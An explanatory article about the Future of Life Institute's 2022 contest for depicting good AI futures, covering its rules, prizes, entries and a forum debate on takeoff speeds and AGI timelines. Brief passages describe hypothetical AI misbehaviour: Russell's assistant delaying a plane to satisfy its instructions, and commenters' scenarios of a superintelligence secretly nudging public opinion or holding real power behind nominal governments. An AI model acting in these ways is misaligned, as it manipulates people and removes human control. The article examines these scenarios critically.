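# Contests and prizes for depicting good futures with advanced AI

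## Worldbuilding, and why an AI safety organisation paid for it

Since 2022 several organisations have offered prize money for detailed descriptions of a future in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has turned out well. The main example is the 2022 worldbuilding contest of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. FLI asked entrants to depict the world of 2045 and explain how it had come about. Its project page, *Worldbuilding competition*, reports 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, and XPRIZE, which runs large prize competitions, later offered prizes with similar aims. FLI usually warns about AI, and its reasons for paying people to imagine good outcomes go back to a long weekend it organised in California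 in 2019.

### What worldbuilding is

Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed, internally consistent imaginary world, including its history, institutions and technology. Novelists do it informally, and Hollywood studios employ people to do it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), explained it through Star Wars in the institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Under the rules of the films' world, the Force exists, faster-than-light travel is easy, and AI is apparently hard, since the robots never get beyond human level. The world also contains particular things that fit those rules, such as the desert planet Tatooine with its own politics. Someone who knows the rules would be surprised to see an object from Star Trek there, which is a fair sign that the world is consistent.

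A story follows some characters through some events, and its writer can leave the rest of the world undefined, but a worldbuilder also has to work out who governs, who owns the machines, and what happened ten years earlier. Many stories can take place in one such world, and FLI asked each team for two, along with a year-by-year timeline and other material.

The difference from a forecast, which estimates how likely something is, matters more for reading the contest entries. Aguirre is involved in forecasting too, having helped create Metaculus, a website where people attach probabilities to future events, according to his biography for the Foresight Institute's *Why Worldbuilding?* But in the post that launched the contest, the Future of Life Institute told entrants that they need not choose the most probable scenario. Their worlds had to be plausible (believable and consistent) and aspirational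 (places where people would want to live). Unlike a forecast, which fails when events go the other way, a worldbuild fails when its parts contradict each other or when no believable path leads to it from the present. A prize is therefore not evidence that the winning world is likely.

### The vocabulary of advanced AI

In the 2022 contest, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI at least as good as a human at every task. *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019), the Future of Life Institute's briefing for its 2019 event, had used the term more broadly, for systems that learn and reason flexibly across many domains, at varying levels of ability. Such a system might learn a new computer game as fast as a person does and take over a range of occupations without excelling at all of them. Aguirre pointed out that under the stricter 2022 definition, machines could do most intellectual and physical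 work, and productivity would soar.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The 2019 briefing defined it more strictly, as a system that outperforms any group of people working without AI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. This is difficult because people rarely state everything they want, and a capable system can do what they asked in a way nobody would have approved. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a comic example in which a man accidentally books his twentieth anniversary dinner with his wife for the same evening as a dinner with a visiting secretary-general. His AI assistant resolves the clash by delaying the secretary-general's plane, which breaks none of his instructions but also delays everyone else on board.

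### The 2019 summit

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the Augmented Intelligence Summit from 28 to 31 March 2019 at a retreat centre in Scotts Valley, California. The organisers asked whether a mixed group could develop a concrete, realistic and shared vision of a good future with AI, detailed enough to inform policy, industry and research. In the announcement, *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, they wrote that they believed so and had designed an experiment to test it. They named no measure of success, so it was an experiment only in a loose sense.

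Aguirre later recalled 40 or 50 people attending. The organisers had planned for more. *AIS Program* (Gronlund, 2019), the agenda published six days before the opening, provided for about 15 groups of five to seven. The organisers gave the groups a ready-made world, "Earth 2045", in which AGI exists under careful human control. Three blocs, led by the US, Europe and China, run very powerful systems that keep the peace between them and prevent rivals from building superintelligence. Economic growth has reached about 10% a year, and AI companies share much of their gain with everyone on Earth. The world also has serious problems, including mass job displacement, tension between the blocs, and AI-assisted attacks that have killed people. FLI described it as neither a prediction nor necessarily a goal.

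The participants then worked on this world in stages:

- On the first evening each group invented a character and talked through a day in that person's life.
- The next morning each group took one area, such as education, healthcare or democratic processes, and worked out what systems the world would need there. They asked what would follow from each assumption and how the world had got to that point. A joint session then combined the results into a single timeline and looked for conflicts.
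- In the afternoon staff from the Foresight Institute divided the participants into teams that attacked and defended Earth 2045, to find its weak points.
- On Saturday Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, ran a role-playing simulation in which groups pursued goals inside the world and reported whether they had succeeded. Participants then pitched projects that might move the real world towards the imagined one, and presented them on Sunday.

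The day in the life and the timeline returned in 2022 as parts of every contest entry. Aguirre valued this kind of exercise because people have to answer more questions when they describe a future concretely. It is easy to say that the future will contain self-driving cars, but a writer who puts a character in one after a night of drinking has to decide who owns the car and whether it spies on its passenger. He also thought that jumping decades ahead frees people from just nudging the present in one direction.

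### An assistant that works only for its user

Aguirre's example of a useful result is the "fiduciary" AI assistant. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, has a legal duty to act in the client's interest. AI systems often have no such duty. Aguirre said in the podcast the idea of giving them one came out of the 2019 worldbuilding and had led to two published papers. He did not name the papers, but two fit his description closely.

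The first comes from *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020). Gaia Dempsey, an entrepreneur, had organised the summit with Aguirre. *AI loyalty* starts from voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which appear to serve the user while their makers earn money from the user's data and purchases. It calls an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible, and puts the user's interests first. The paper argues that disclosure alone would not be enough, because companies would bury the notices in terms of use that nobody reads, or display so many that people would click them away. It therefore proposes removing the conflict by having makers earn money only by charging for the assistant, through a subscription or the price of a phone. The conflict would return if revenue depended on what the assistant does, such as which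 product it recommends.

They also discuss Russell's delayed plane, his objection to this kind of loyalty. Russell proposes an assistant that weighs consequences for everybody. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's consideration for others, with a required minimum weight for other people's interests and some hard ethical limits. This works for a decent user with a clumsy assistant but, as they concede, it helps less when the user has bad intentions. The required minimum also moves away from pure loyalty and towards Russell's position.

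They doubt that the market will provide enforcement, since consumers have usually preferred speed and low prices to privacy or transparency. They look instead to legislation or consumer-protection law, under which a regulator could treat an assistant with a hidden conflict of interest as a deceptive product. The obstacle is that a court would have to define a user's "best interest" and decide what to do when a user's interests clash.

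The second paper, *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021), has the same four authors and became a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. It widens the question from assistants to AI that supplements or replaces advisers, doctors, lawyers and therapists, and argues that some roles should require loyalty.

The link between the summit and the papers is credible, but it is unclear how much credit the summit deserves. The 2019 briefing describes the fiduciary assistant almost completely, comparing it to lawyers and financial advisers and contrasting it with Siri and Alexa, and the first paper followed a year later. Participants may have developed the idea, but FLI had already put it in the briefing, which it wrote for them to read before they arrived. In the briefing's scenario, a big AI company introduces such assistants as a marketing concept in 2029, and the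 EU and US adopt standards for them in 2032.

So if worldbuilding produced the idea, it was probably the organisers' own worldbuilding during the preparations. Aguirre and his colleague Ariel Conn had taken a training session for these, according to a Future of Life Institute newsletter. Aguirre and colleagues also build on an existing proposal to regulate large technology companies as "information fiduciaries", and they do not mention the summit in the first paper. Aguirre says only that he doubts they would "necessarily" have thought along those lines otherwise.

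The idea carried over into FLI's policy work. Its *GDC submission*, which advised the United Nations on a Global Digital Compact, listed loyalty to the user among its core principles for AI. In the briefing, Earth 2045 also has a Windfall Trust, a fund that would collect part of AI companies' exceptional profits and in which every person on Earth would hold one share. By late 2024 FLI was turning a real project of the same name into a separate non-profit, according to its page *The Windfall Trust*. FLI does not credit the summit there, so the shared name only suggests a connection.

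### What FLI wanted from the 2022 contest

FLI set out four goals in its launch post: to encourage people to think more positively about the future, find ideas for its policy work and other projects, meet potential collaborators, and improve its messaging.

The first goal rests on FLI's argument that nobody can steer technology in a good direction without knowing what they are aiming for, and that nobody can know which future they would prefer without first imagining the possible ones. FLI thought that far too little effort went into this, while film and television supplied many dystopias. Aguirre compared the problem to parenthood. Parents are right to imagine all the ways their child could come to harm, because that is how they prevent it. But a parent who imagined nothing else would miss the child's opportunities and be unable to weigh risks against benefits. He thought societies had a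 worse problem than anxiety, which was that they let technology and markets carry them along as though they had no choice.

Aguirre expected events to stray from the imagined world, as they stray from plans in a person's life, and argued only that someone with a goal tends to end up nearer to it than someone without one. The comparison's weak point is that a parent can settle on a hope for a child and act on it, whereas a society contains people who want incompatible things. Anna Yelizarova, who presented the contest with Aguirre, admitted that agreeing on a future would be a huge challenge. She said that FLI was not pushing for any particular future and wanted entries from many countries and professions. That is a sensible precaution, especially since, as Aguirre remarked, fictional dystopias usually begin as somebody's attempt at utopia. It also means that the contest could supply a range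 of goals but not choose between them.

Yelizarova gave another reason for asking for hopeful worlds: she thinks they are harder to build than bleak ones. A writer can wreck a world with a single failure, but to make a good future detailed and believable, they have to propose answers to the problems standing in its way. FLI's second goal was to collect those answers. It asked every team how its world had avoided an AI arms race and kept AGI safe and under control, and it planned to investigate promising replies and perhaps advocate for them. It cited the summit as precedent, saying that several of its current policy initiatives had begun there.

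The precedent is weaker than it looks. In the one case Aguirre described, people who already worked on AI policy had an idea while building a world, then spent two years writing it up themselves. For the contest to produce a similar result, a stranger had to have the idea, a judge or staff member had to notice it among 144 entries, and somebody at FLI had to care enough to pursue it.

The other two goals were more practical. FLI wanted to meet people outside its usual circles, which overlapped heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It was short of artists and writers in particular, and was becoming more interested in storytelling as a way to talk about risk. FLI also wanted to improve its messaging. It worried that vivid warnings could turn people against a technology altogether, however small the danger, and that reassurance about safety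 measures gave them no reason to accept any risk. It hoped the winning worlds would provide concrete pictures of the benefits to set beside its warnings. It was also considering bringing in screenwriters and film-makers to produce fiction from those worlds, or placing some of the short stories in prominent publications.

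## The rules, entry requirements and prizes of the 2022 contest

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the contest on 1 January 2022 and accepted entries until 15 April. People could enter alone or in teams. The *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited writers, economists, scientists, AI researchers, students, film-makers, geopolitics specialists and science-fiction fans. FLI offered workshops on worldbuilding and help for people who had no team. Entrants could invent almost any institutions and machines, but they had to accept seven assumptions about 2045, which FLI called the ground rules.

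### The ground rules

The Future of Life Institute's launch post set them out as follows:

1. It is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for five years or more.
3. Technology is advancing fast, and AI is changing the world one sector at a time.
4. The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
6. Problems remain, but there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
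7. The world is not dystopian, and its future looks bright.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 2045 because it is fairly close. In FLI's podcast episode about the contest, Yelizarova said that most people alive now could expect to see that year, which makes it easy to imagine. FLI wanted entrants to keep much of what exists today and work out how people had dealt with problems already in view, whereas a writer who sets a world in the distant future can reinvent almost everything. Yelizarova said that FLI might try a more distant date another time.

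The rule about AGI reflects FLI's own work, much of which concerns AI. The five-year minimum meant that AGI had to arrive by 2040 at the latest. Entrants therefore had to describe a society that had lived with AGI for years and explain why nothing had gone badly wrong in that time. The rule about sectors made it easier for people outside the AI field to enter, since they could concentrate on how AI had changed an industry they knew.

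Aguirre explained that FLI treated AI as the one big change and used the rules on geopolitics to try to keep the rest of the world roughly as it was in 2022, when the US, the EU and China were the main centres of power. He could imagine a single world government, or power spread among a huge number of small states, but FLI excluded both so that entrants would start from something familiar. India, Africa and South America could advance without quite becoming main centres of power. The sixth rule, which excluded events such as a pandemic that kills half of humanity or a nuclear war between the US and Russia, was partly cautious and partly optimistic. The seventh was more optimistic, because FLI wanted to collect futures that people might aspire to.

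One of the organisers gave similar reasoning in the comments under the launch post, and described the approach as "varying one thing at a time". The organiser wrote that FLI had wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and did not claim that it was the most probable one. The approach only partly resembles a laboratory experiment. A chemist can hold the temperature constant while changing something else, but AGI would itself put pressure on the balance of power and the risk of war. Holding those constant in a scenario raises the question of what people would have to do to keep them stable, but doesn't show how AGI would affect them.

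Aguirre acknowledged some tension between the enormous power of AGI and a world that otherwise looked much like the present one, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. On 21 January FLI added a note to the launch post making the same point and explaining that it had designed the rules to focus participants on how to avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. Some readers still thought that no plausible world could satisfy all the rules.

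The rules required every entrant to describe 23 years without a major war, so their agreement on this point is not evidence of how likely peace is, or even of whether they expected it. The entries differ in how they explain the peace, so FLI could learn something from those explanations.

### What counted as plausible and aspirational

Entries had to follow the ground rules and depict a plausible, aspirational world. According to the Future of Life Institute's project page, a plausible world could be speculative as long as it was believable and consistent. Aguirre said in the podcast that a world should also obey the laws of physics and contain only technology that could plausibly exist by 2045.

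A reader can easily check whether a story contradicts the timeline, or whether a spaceship travels faster than light. It is much harder to judge whether the US and China would sign a particular treaty in 2031, and sensible readers could disagree about it. Most of the interesting claims in a worldbuild are similarly hard to judge, because FLI asked mainly about politics and institutions.

Aguirre wanted aspirational worlds to be good "unironically and unapologetically", and said there were very few fictional worlds most people would feel happy to be in. Yelizarova described a more modest aim in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. She said FLI was not trying to push utopia, and only wanted to show non-dystopian futures to give people something to work towards. The worlds in the contest still had conflicts and struggles.

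These two standards are quite different. Aguirre called the present world "pretty okay" for a lot of people, so a 2045 slightly better than 2022 would easily pass as not dystopian, which the seventh ground rule already required. A world that gives people a goal has to be better than that, and then it matters whose wishes count. A deeply religious farmer and a programmer in San Francisco may want to live in very different places. FLI left this question to the judges and the public instead of trying to settle it in the rules. It later asked the public which worlds they found aspirational, expecting everyone to have a different opinion.

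### The four parts of an entry

Every entry contained a timeline, two short stories, answers to a set of prompts, and a piece of art or other media.

The timeline had to include two events and one data point for each year from 2022 to 2045, or 48 events and 24 data points in total. Events were things such as inventions, international agreements or the founding of institutions. Data points were numbers, such as a change in gross domestic product (GDP) or life expectancy. Entrants who covered fewer than 23 years were at a disadvantage in the judging, and FLI disqualified anyone who covered fewer than ten.

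The timeline makes it hard for teams to skip over how the world gets from the present to 2045. A team that wants every country to share the profits of AI companies with its citizens by then has to decide which country does this first, in which year, and what persuades or overrules the companies. If the team's figures show the economy doubling in the same period, the timeline should include events that could cause that growth.

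Each story described a day in one person's life in 2045, in 750 to 1,000 words. The two stories could follow the same person or different people in the same world.

The media piece could be a picture, a video, music or anything else without text. Yelizarova explained that text was excluded because the rest of the entry was already in writing. Video and music could last up to five minutes. Entrants had to create the piece after the contest opened, so they could not submit old work with a new caption.

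FLI limited each answer to 250 words, except for one that could run to 500. The launch post contained 14 prompts, so the answers could total 3,750 words. The two stories could add 2,000 more, for a maximum of 5,750 words excluding the timeline, or about a dozen printed pages. That is a lot of work for a chance of a prize, but very little space to describe how the world works and 23 years of its history.

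The parts also had to fit together. FLI suggested that a story might show an institution or a technology that the team had explained in its answers. Yelizarova encouraged teams to use the answers to shape the timeline and the stories. Judges could then spot contradictions between the parts, such as a nurse in a story spending the afternoon filling in forms when the team's answers said AI had ended paperwork in hospitals.

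### The 14 prompts

Four of the prompts were about controlling AI. FLI asked how the world had kept AGI safe and under control, at least so far. It asked whether one AI system was much more powerful than the others, a few were, or many were about equal. It also asked how the world had avoided AI arms races and wars, and which changes in how countries govern new technologies had been important.

A team's answer to one of these questions limits what it can say about the others. If one system is far ahead, the team has to explain who controls it and why everybody else puts up with that. If many systems are about equal, safety depends on every owner, and the team has to explain what restrains the most careless one. An arms race is also easier to avoid between two rivals than among fifty, because two can watch each other much more closely.

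The prompt with the 500-word limit asked who holds national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China, and how advanced AI had changed this, if at all. An answer that covered all three equally had fewer than 170 words for each.

Two prompts dealt with inequality. In one, FLI asked whether wealth was more or less equally distributed than in 2022, by how much, and how this had happened. Teams were to answer using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure that runs from zero, where everyone has the same, to one, where a single person has everything. In the other, FLI asked for the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and how and why this had changed. Teams had to give numbers and comparisons, so a general claim that AI had made everybody rich was not enough.

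Two more questions covered human rights. FLI asked which of the rights in the United Nations declaration people in the US enjoyed more fully than in 2022 and which less fully, then asked the same about another country of the team's choice. Asking about the losses was a good idea, since a team trying to win a prize for an attractive world has an incentive to leave them out. For example, a world with excellent security against rogue AI might well have less privacy, and teams could say so in their answers.

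In the remaining five, FLI wanted teams to name and describe particular things:

- a new social institution
- a new technology other than AI
- a major problem that AI had solved
- a sector that AI had transformed
- a trend in how people find fulfilment

The last of these matters because the contest's definition of AGI implies that machines can do every task at least as well as people. Many people would then lose the job that gives their days a purpose, even if they had plenty of money.

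The main weakness of the format is its equal word limits. Nobody in 2022 knew how to ensure that an AI system more capable than its makers would do what they intended, and many researchers considered this the hardest problem in the field. Entrants had 250 words to address it, the same as for the effect of AI on tourism. That is enough to name a safety mechanism and say who runs it, but not to show that it would work.

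*Team Harmonic AGI's Answers*, which the Harmonic AGI Team entered in the contest and put online, describes a world where parts of the AI industry turn away from maximising speed and money and towards a vaguely defined "harmonization". A system called Unity Logic develops into AGI in 2039, after almost 15 years of scrutiny by councils and committees. The committees argue about whether the system will have suitable goals, but the team does not explain how the committees could have found out, or what they could have done if the goals had turned out to be bad.

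To address arms races, the team invented the Jedi Force Framework, a group of anonymous engineers who build weapons that can disable other weapons. The idea is original, but a government whose missiles stopped working might well see the engineers as an enemy. On inequality, the team reported that 70% of countries had a Gini coefficient below 0.4. It gave no figure for 2022, so the answer does not show how much inequality had changed, which was half of the question.

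Its answer about a problem that AI had solved is more convincing. The team chose refugee resettlement and described a system that matches refugees with communities, much as a dating app matches people. The system considers housing, jobs, natural resources and both sides' values, and suggests how local businesses could adapt to the new arrivals. Most of this could be built, and a city government could try it on a small scale.

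The Harmonic AGI Team counted 13 questions rather than 14, so FLI may have combined two of them in the version entrants received. If so, the maximum length would have been slightly different.

### How FLI judged the entries

FLI received 144 entries. If every team had used its full word allowance, the answers and stories would have totalled about 828,000 words, excluding timelines and videos. One judge reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 55 hours. FLI therefore reviewed the entries itself first and passed only the best to the panel of judges, according to Jones (2022), in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*.

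The judges had a month to choose 20 finalists. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published these in May, along with five honourable mentions, and put every finalist's world online with a feedback form. In the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022), it asked readers which worlds they found plausible and which aspirational, and promised to pass their views to FLI staff, the judges and the creators. The judges were then to use the comments to rank the finalists and so decide who won which prize.

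In its launch post, FLI did not name the judges or publish a scoring scheme. It required each world to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules. The only other guidance was that the four parts should fit together and that short timelines would count against entrants. FLI did not explain how much weight each criterion carried or how the judges would combine the public's opinion with their own.

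It is also unclear how well the comments represented the public. Jackson Wagner, a finalist, asked for feedback from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in that movement. In *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, he made clear that he was a contestant, described his rivals' worlds generously and recommended several of them, and joked that his own was the best and most deserving of attention. There was nothing improper in this, but people who follow a finalist's link are not a cross-section of society, and the forum's readers belonged to the circle that FLI was hoping to look beyond.

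FLI had planned to announce the winners on 15 June. CSER (2022), the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gave the same date when its joint team with another Cambridge centre reached the final. The results came about two weeks late. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), which announces the team's second prize, is dated 30 June.

### The prize money

Sources differ on the size of the prize fund. FLI offered more than $100,000 in its launch post and up to $100,000 on its project page, while IEEE Spectrum reported up to $140,000. The listed prizes add up to at most $70,000. The winner would get $20,000, two runners-up $10,000 each, five third-placed entries $2,000 each, and ten fourth-placed entries $1,000 each, for a total of $60,000. The judges could also award up to five discretionary prizes of up to $2,000 each.

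The difference comes from a bonus for teams. Aguirre thought that people would enjoy the work more and get more done in groups, but a fixed prize discourages teams because each new member reduces everybody else's share. FLI therefore increased the prize with team size, doubling it for a team of five. If teams of five had won every prize, and the doubling had applied to the discretionary prizes too, FLI would have paid $140,000, which matches the figure in IEEE Spectrum.

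| Prize | Number | Solo entrant | Team of five | Each of five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Discretionary | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $4,000 | up to $800 |

Each member of a winning team of five would therefore receive $8,000, or two fifths of what a solo winner would get. Without the bonus, each would have received $4,000, or one fifth. For someone who cared only about the money, joining a team of five would make sense only if the team were more than two and a half times as likely to win as that person would be alone. A team is more attractive to someone short of time, because five people can divide the writing, the artwork and the timeline between them. If the total work stays the same, members of a winning team earn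 twice as much per hour as a solo winner.

The first prize and the two second prizes made up $40,000 of the $60,000, and the ten fourth prizes together equaled one second prize. With 18 ranked prizes for 20 finalists, nearly every finalist could expect something, and the final ranking mainly decided how much, from $1,000 to $20,000. Aguirre said that a judge who loved a film could give it a discretionary prize even if the rest of the entry was not good enough to win, which gave artists a reason to enter without an expert on arms control.

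### Who took part

The 352 entrants formed 144 teams. About one team in seven reached the final, and there was one ranked prize for every eight teams.

The average team had only 2.4 members, so the bonus did not persuade most people to form large groups. At most 52 of the 144 teams could have had five members, even if every other entrant had worked alone. The true number was probably much lower, since some people must have entered in pairs or threes.

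Entrants came from 44 countries. IEEE Spectrum interviewed two sets of finalists: Rebecca Rapple, who worked alone in Portland, Oregon, and a team of three from Nairobi. Another finalist team had seven members with backgrounds in AI governance and existential risk, according to Wagner, who thought their world read like a United Nations report.

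## The argument over the contest's assumptions

In January 2022, some readers argued in the comments under FLI's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum that no plausible world could satisfy the ground rules. They expected AGI to lead so quickly to something far more powerful that there would not be five calm years with AGI.

### The objection

One of the first commenters under the Future of Life Institute's post expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and a technological singularity at about the same time. A singularity is a burst of technological progress so fast that people living before it cannot predict what the world will look like afterwards. With the points that other readers added, the argument runs as follows:

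1. AGI leads to superintelligence within a couple of years.
2. Superintelligence overturns the balance of power, because whoever controls it can outdo everybody else. If nobody controls it, the system itself can.
3. FLI's rules require at least five years of AGI and a steady balance between the US, the EU and China.
4. So no world that obeys the rules is plausible.

Anyone who accepts the first two premises has to accept the conclusion, since FLI wrote the third itself. FLI also required every world to be plausible, so on this view it asked entrants for something impossible.

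Some readers also thought the contest would do harm. One found the rules "actively inconsistent" and expected stories that followed them to "actively communicate wrong assumptions". The commenter Czynski went much further, drawing on *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that a truly good future would frighten us, much as parts of modern life would amaze and disgust Benjamin Franklin. Czynski concluded that FLI was asking for an "unrealistically familiar and tame" picture, that promoting it would amount to lying, and that, at worst, FLI's staff would come to believe the stories and set their priorities by them. Czynski advised entrants to ignore the rules about wars and the balance of power.

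Calling this lying is unfair, because FLI wrote in the same post that the worlds were not predictions. But FLI also hoped to use the winning worlds in its public messages and to publish some of the stories in prominent places. The worry about wrong assumptions is reasonable in those settings, because readers would not have the rules in front of them.

Czynski also thought that the rules assumed economist Robin Hanson's view that AI improves in many small steps, developers borrow from one another, and many AGIs of similar strength appear without any of them racing ahead. Czynski objected that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had produced most of the major advances until then. That evidence is now dated, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google to build the best models. Czynski added that Hanson expected digital copies of human minds to dominate the future, so even Hanson's view did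 not lead to the world FLI's rules described.

### FLI's reply

One of the organisers answered that a rapid takeoff, in which AI quickly goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, was not guaranteed. They cited Metaculus, where the community then gave about a 20% chance to a gap of more than 60 months. They added that superintelligence need not mean a singularity, and conceded that the rules were "arguably a bit conservative" about what AGI could do. The rules varied one thing at a time, and FLI hoped to try more radical assumptions later.

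A 20% chance is enough to answer the claim that no such world is plausible, and a careful entrant could state that their world assumes the longer gap. But the same forecast puts an 80% chance on a shorter gap, and the contest's other rules have to hold as well. If the balance of power survived in only half of the slow takeoffs, for example, the chance would fall to 10%. That is still acceptable in a contest that did not ask for the most probable future, but anyone who used the winning worlds to plan would need to account for the low probability.

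Another reader doubted that the forecast meant much, arguing that the forecasters might mostly be people who do not expect a singularity, since those who do have little reason to collect points on a forecasting website that would be worthless after it. The organiser replied that forecasters on Metaculus do not have to tie up any assets, and that the best of them knew the arguments about AI well. The reader accepted the correction but pointed out that Metaculus was less than ten years old, so nobody there could have a track record on questions that take decades to settle.

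The organiser did not say which question the 20% came from. A similar Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), had opened two days before the contest and asks how long after a "weak" AGI superintelligence will arrive. The median forecast was about 42 months in 2024 and about 30 months in a 2025 copy. In the 2025 copy, forecasters put a quarter of the probability above 120 months, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of it lay above 60. These forecasts make a gap of more than five years likelier than the organiser's figure did. But weak AGI is a lower bar than the contest's AGI, so the gap after it should be longer.

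### Slow and fast takeoff

People use "slow" and "fast" for takeoffs in at least two ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by how long they last: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, used the size of the world economy instead. He defined a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and over eight years before it first doubles in two. In a fast takeoff, the economy grows at an ordinary pace and then doubles within a year, without an intermediate stage as a warning. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would probably build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it would already transform the world.

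Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense, meaning times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period up to four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff would therefore have no precedent in the last 5,000 years. This is some reason to expect a slow takeoff if the economic record is a good guide to AGI, which is part of the dispute.

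### The growth arithmetic

One of the commenters, Rohin, noticed that the meaning of "AGI" left entrants some freedom. They could apply the word to the AI that existed about seven years before the singularity. Five years later, in 2045, the singularity would still be two years away. In a reply to Czynski, a commenter used Christiano's test to show how this could work:

1. An economy that doubles in eight years grows by about 9% a year on average, which the commenter described as roughly double the rate at the time.
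2. Growth speeds up during those eight years, so suppose that it reaches 9% halfway through. Four years of the doubling remain.
3. The first two-year doubling starts only after the eight-year doubling has ended. It takes two more years, with growth of about 41% a year.
4. The first half-year doubling comes after that, and the singularity later still.

If AGI is the AI that exists when growth reaches 9%, then it arrives more than six years before the singularity (four plus two, plus whatever comes after), and FLI's rules require only five.

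The arithmetic is correct, but the argument works only if AGI arrives as early as step 2. Under the contest's strict definition of AGI, it is hard to see why an economy would grow by only 9% a year, unless governments or shortages of something else held it back. If AGI in that sense arrived at the start of the two-year doubling, the arithmetic would guarantee only a little more than two years before the singularity, and the entrant would face the first objection again.

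A later model supports the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the researcher Tom Davidson's prediction that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. An entrant who used Davidson's estimates would have about four years between AGI and significantly superhuman AI even if AGI meant the 20% stage, and no more than one if it meant the 100% stage.

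### Could the balance of power survive a slow takeoff?

Czynski was not convinced by the arithmetic and argued that an eight-year doubling was implausible once AI systems had begun to improve themselves, because each improvement would speed up the next. Czynski also argued that even an eight-year doubling would seriously disrupt geopolitics, and said that FLI's rules described "no takeoff at all", only change at the pace of ordinary economic growth.

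The commenter's numbers support the second point. In the five years after growth reached 9%, the world economy would roughly double, which takes about 23 years at 3%. The gains would probably be uneven. If one bloc grew by 41% a year for two years while its rival grew by 9%, its economy would expand by about two thirds relative to the rival's. The US, the EU and China could keep a balance if they grew at similar rates, but an entrant would have to explain why they did.

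Slow takeoffs in Christiano's sense can also be very abrupt. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* imagines an economy in which AI can replace any worker and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Four years before that doubling begins, AI produces only about 1% as much as people. The economy almost doubles over those four years, so the takeoff very nearly counts as slow, although AI goes from barely noticeable to dominant in five years.

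The objection can hold even if its first premise is false. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion but still expect AI to make the economy double every year or two. Growth that fast would strain the balance of power even without superintelligence. The organiser's 20% figure concerned how soon superintelligence would arrive, so it did not answer this version of the objection.

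### Explaining the calm

FLI had left entrants to explain the calm, and some commenters tried. One reader who defended the contest imagined asking an obedient superintelligence to give humanity 15% growth a year for 30 years by quietly leaking designs for new technologies. The system would also nudge public opinion away from large wars. The reader admitted that the story left out the most important part, how anybody came to control such a system. It is also doubtful that people would want a machine secretly managing their opinions.

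Another commenter, kokotajlod (probably the Daniel Kokotajlo who wrote the historical study), suggested that the AGI might hold all the real power. It would leave many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people still wanted those governments to matter, and would release its inventions slowly to avoid shocking anybody. This would satisfy the wording of the rules without a real balance of power.

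Czynski replied that neither kind of restraint would last, because a second or third developer would soon build an AGI and use it less cautiously. Another reader thought that a true AGI could stop its rivals without much upheaval. Both positions imply that someone, such as a single dominant AI, the company that owns it, or governments working together, has to prevent others from building dangerous systems. The defender of the contest worried that FLI would be willing to publish only worlds in which governments cooperate to do this, even if secret control by a small group of developers were more plausible.

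### The rules and the forecasts of 2026

FLI's rules require AGI to arrive by 2040, and forecasters in 2026 disagreed about whether it would. Metaculus's July 2026 list of AGI questions gave an estimate of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with outstanding forecasting records, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. Recent progress makes the earlier date easier to believe. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos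 Preview at 16 hours or more. An early AGI would satisfy FLI's rule more easily but make the peace harder to explain, because an entrant would have to account for about 13 peaceful years instead of five if AGI arrived in 2032.

### The limits of required optimism

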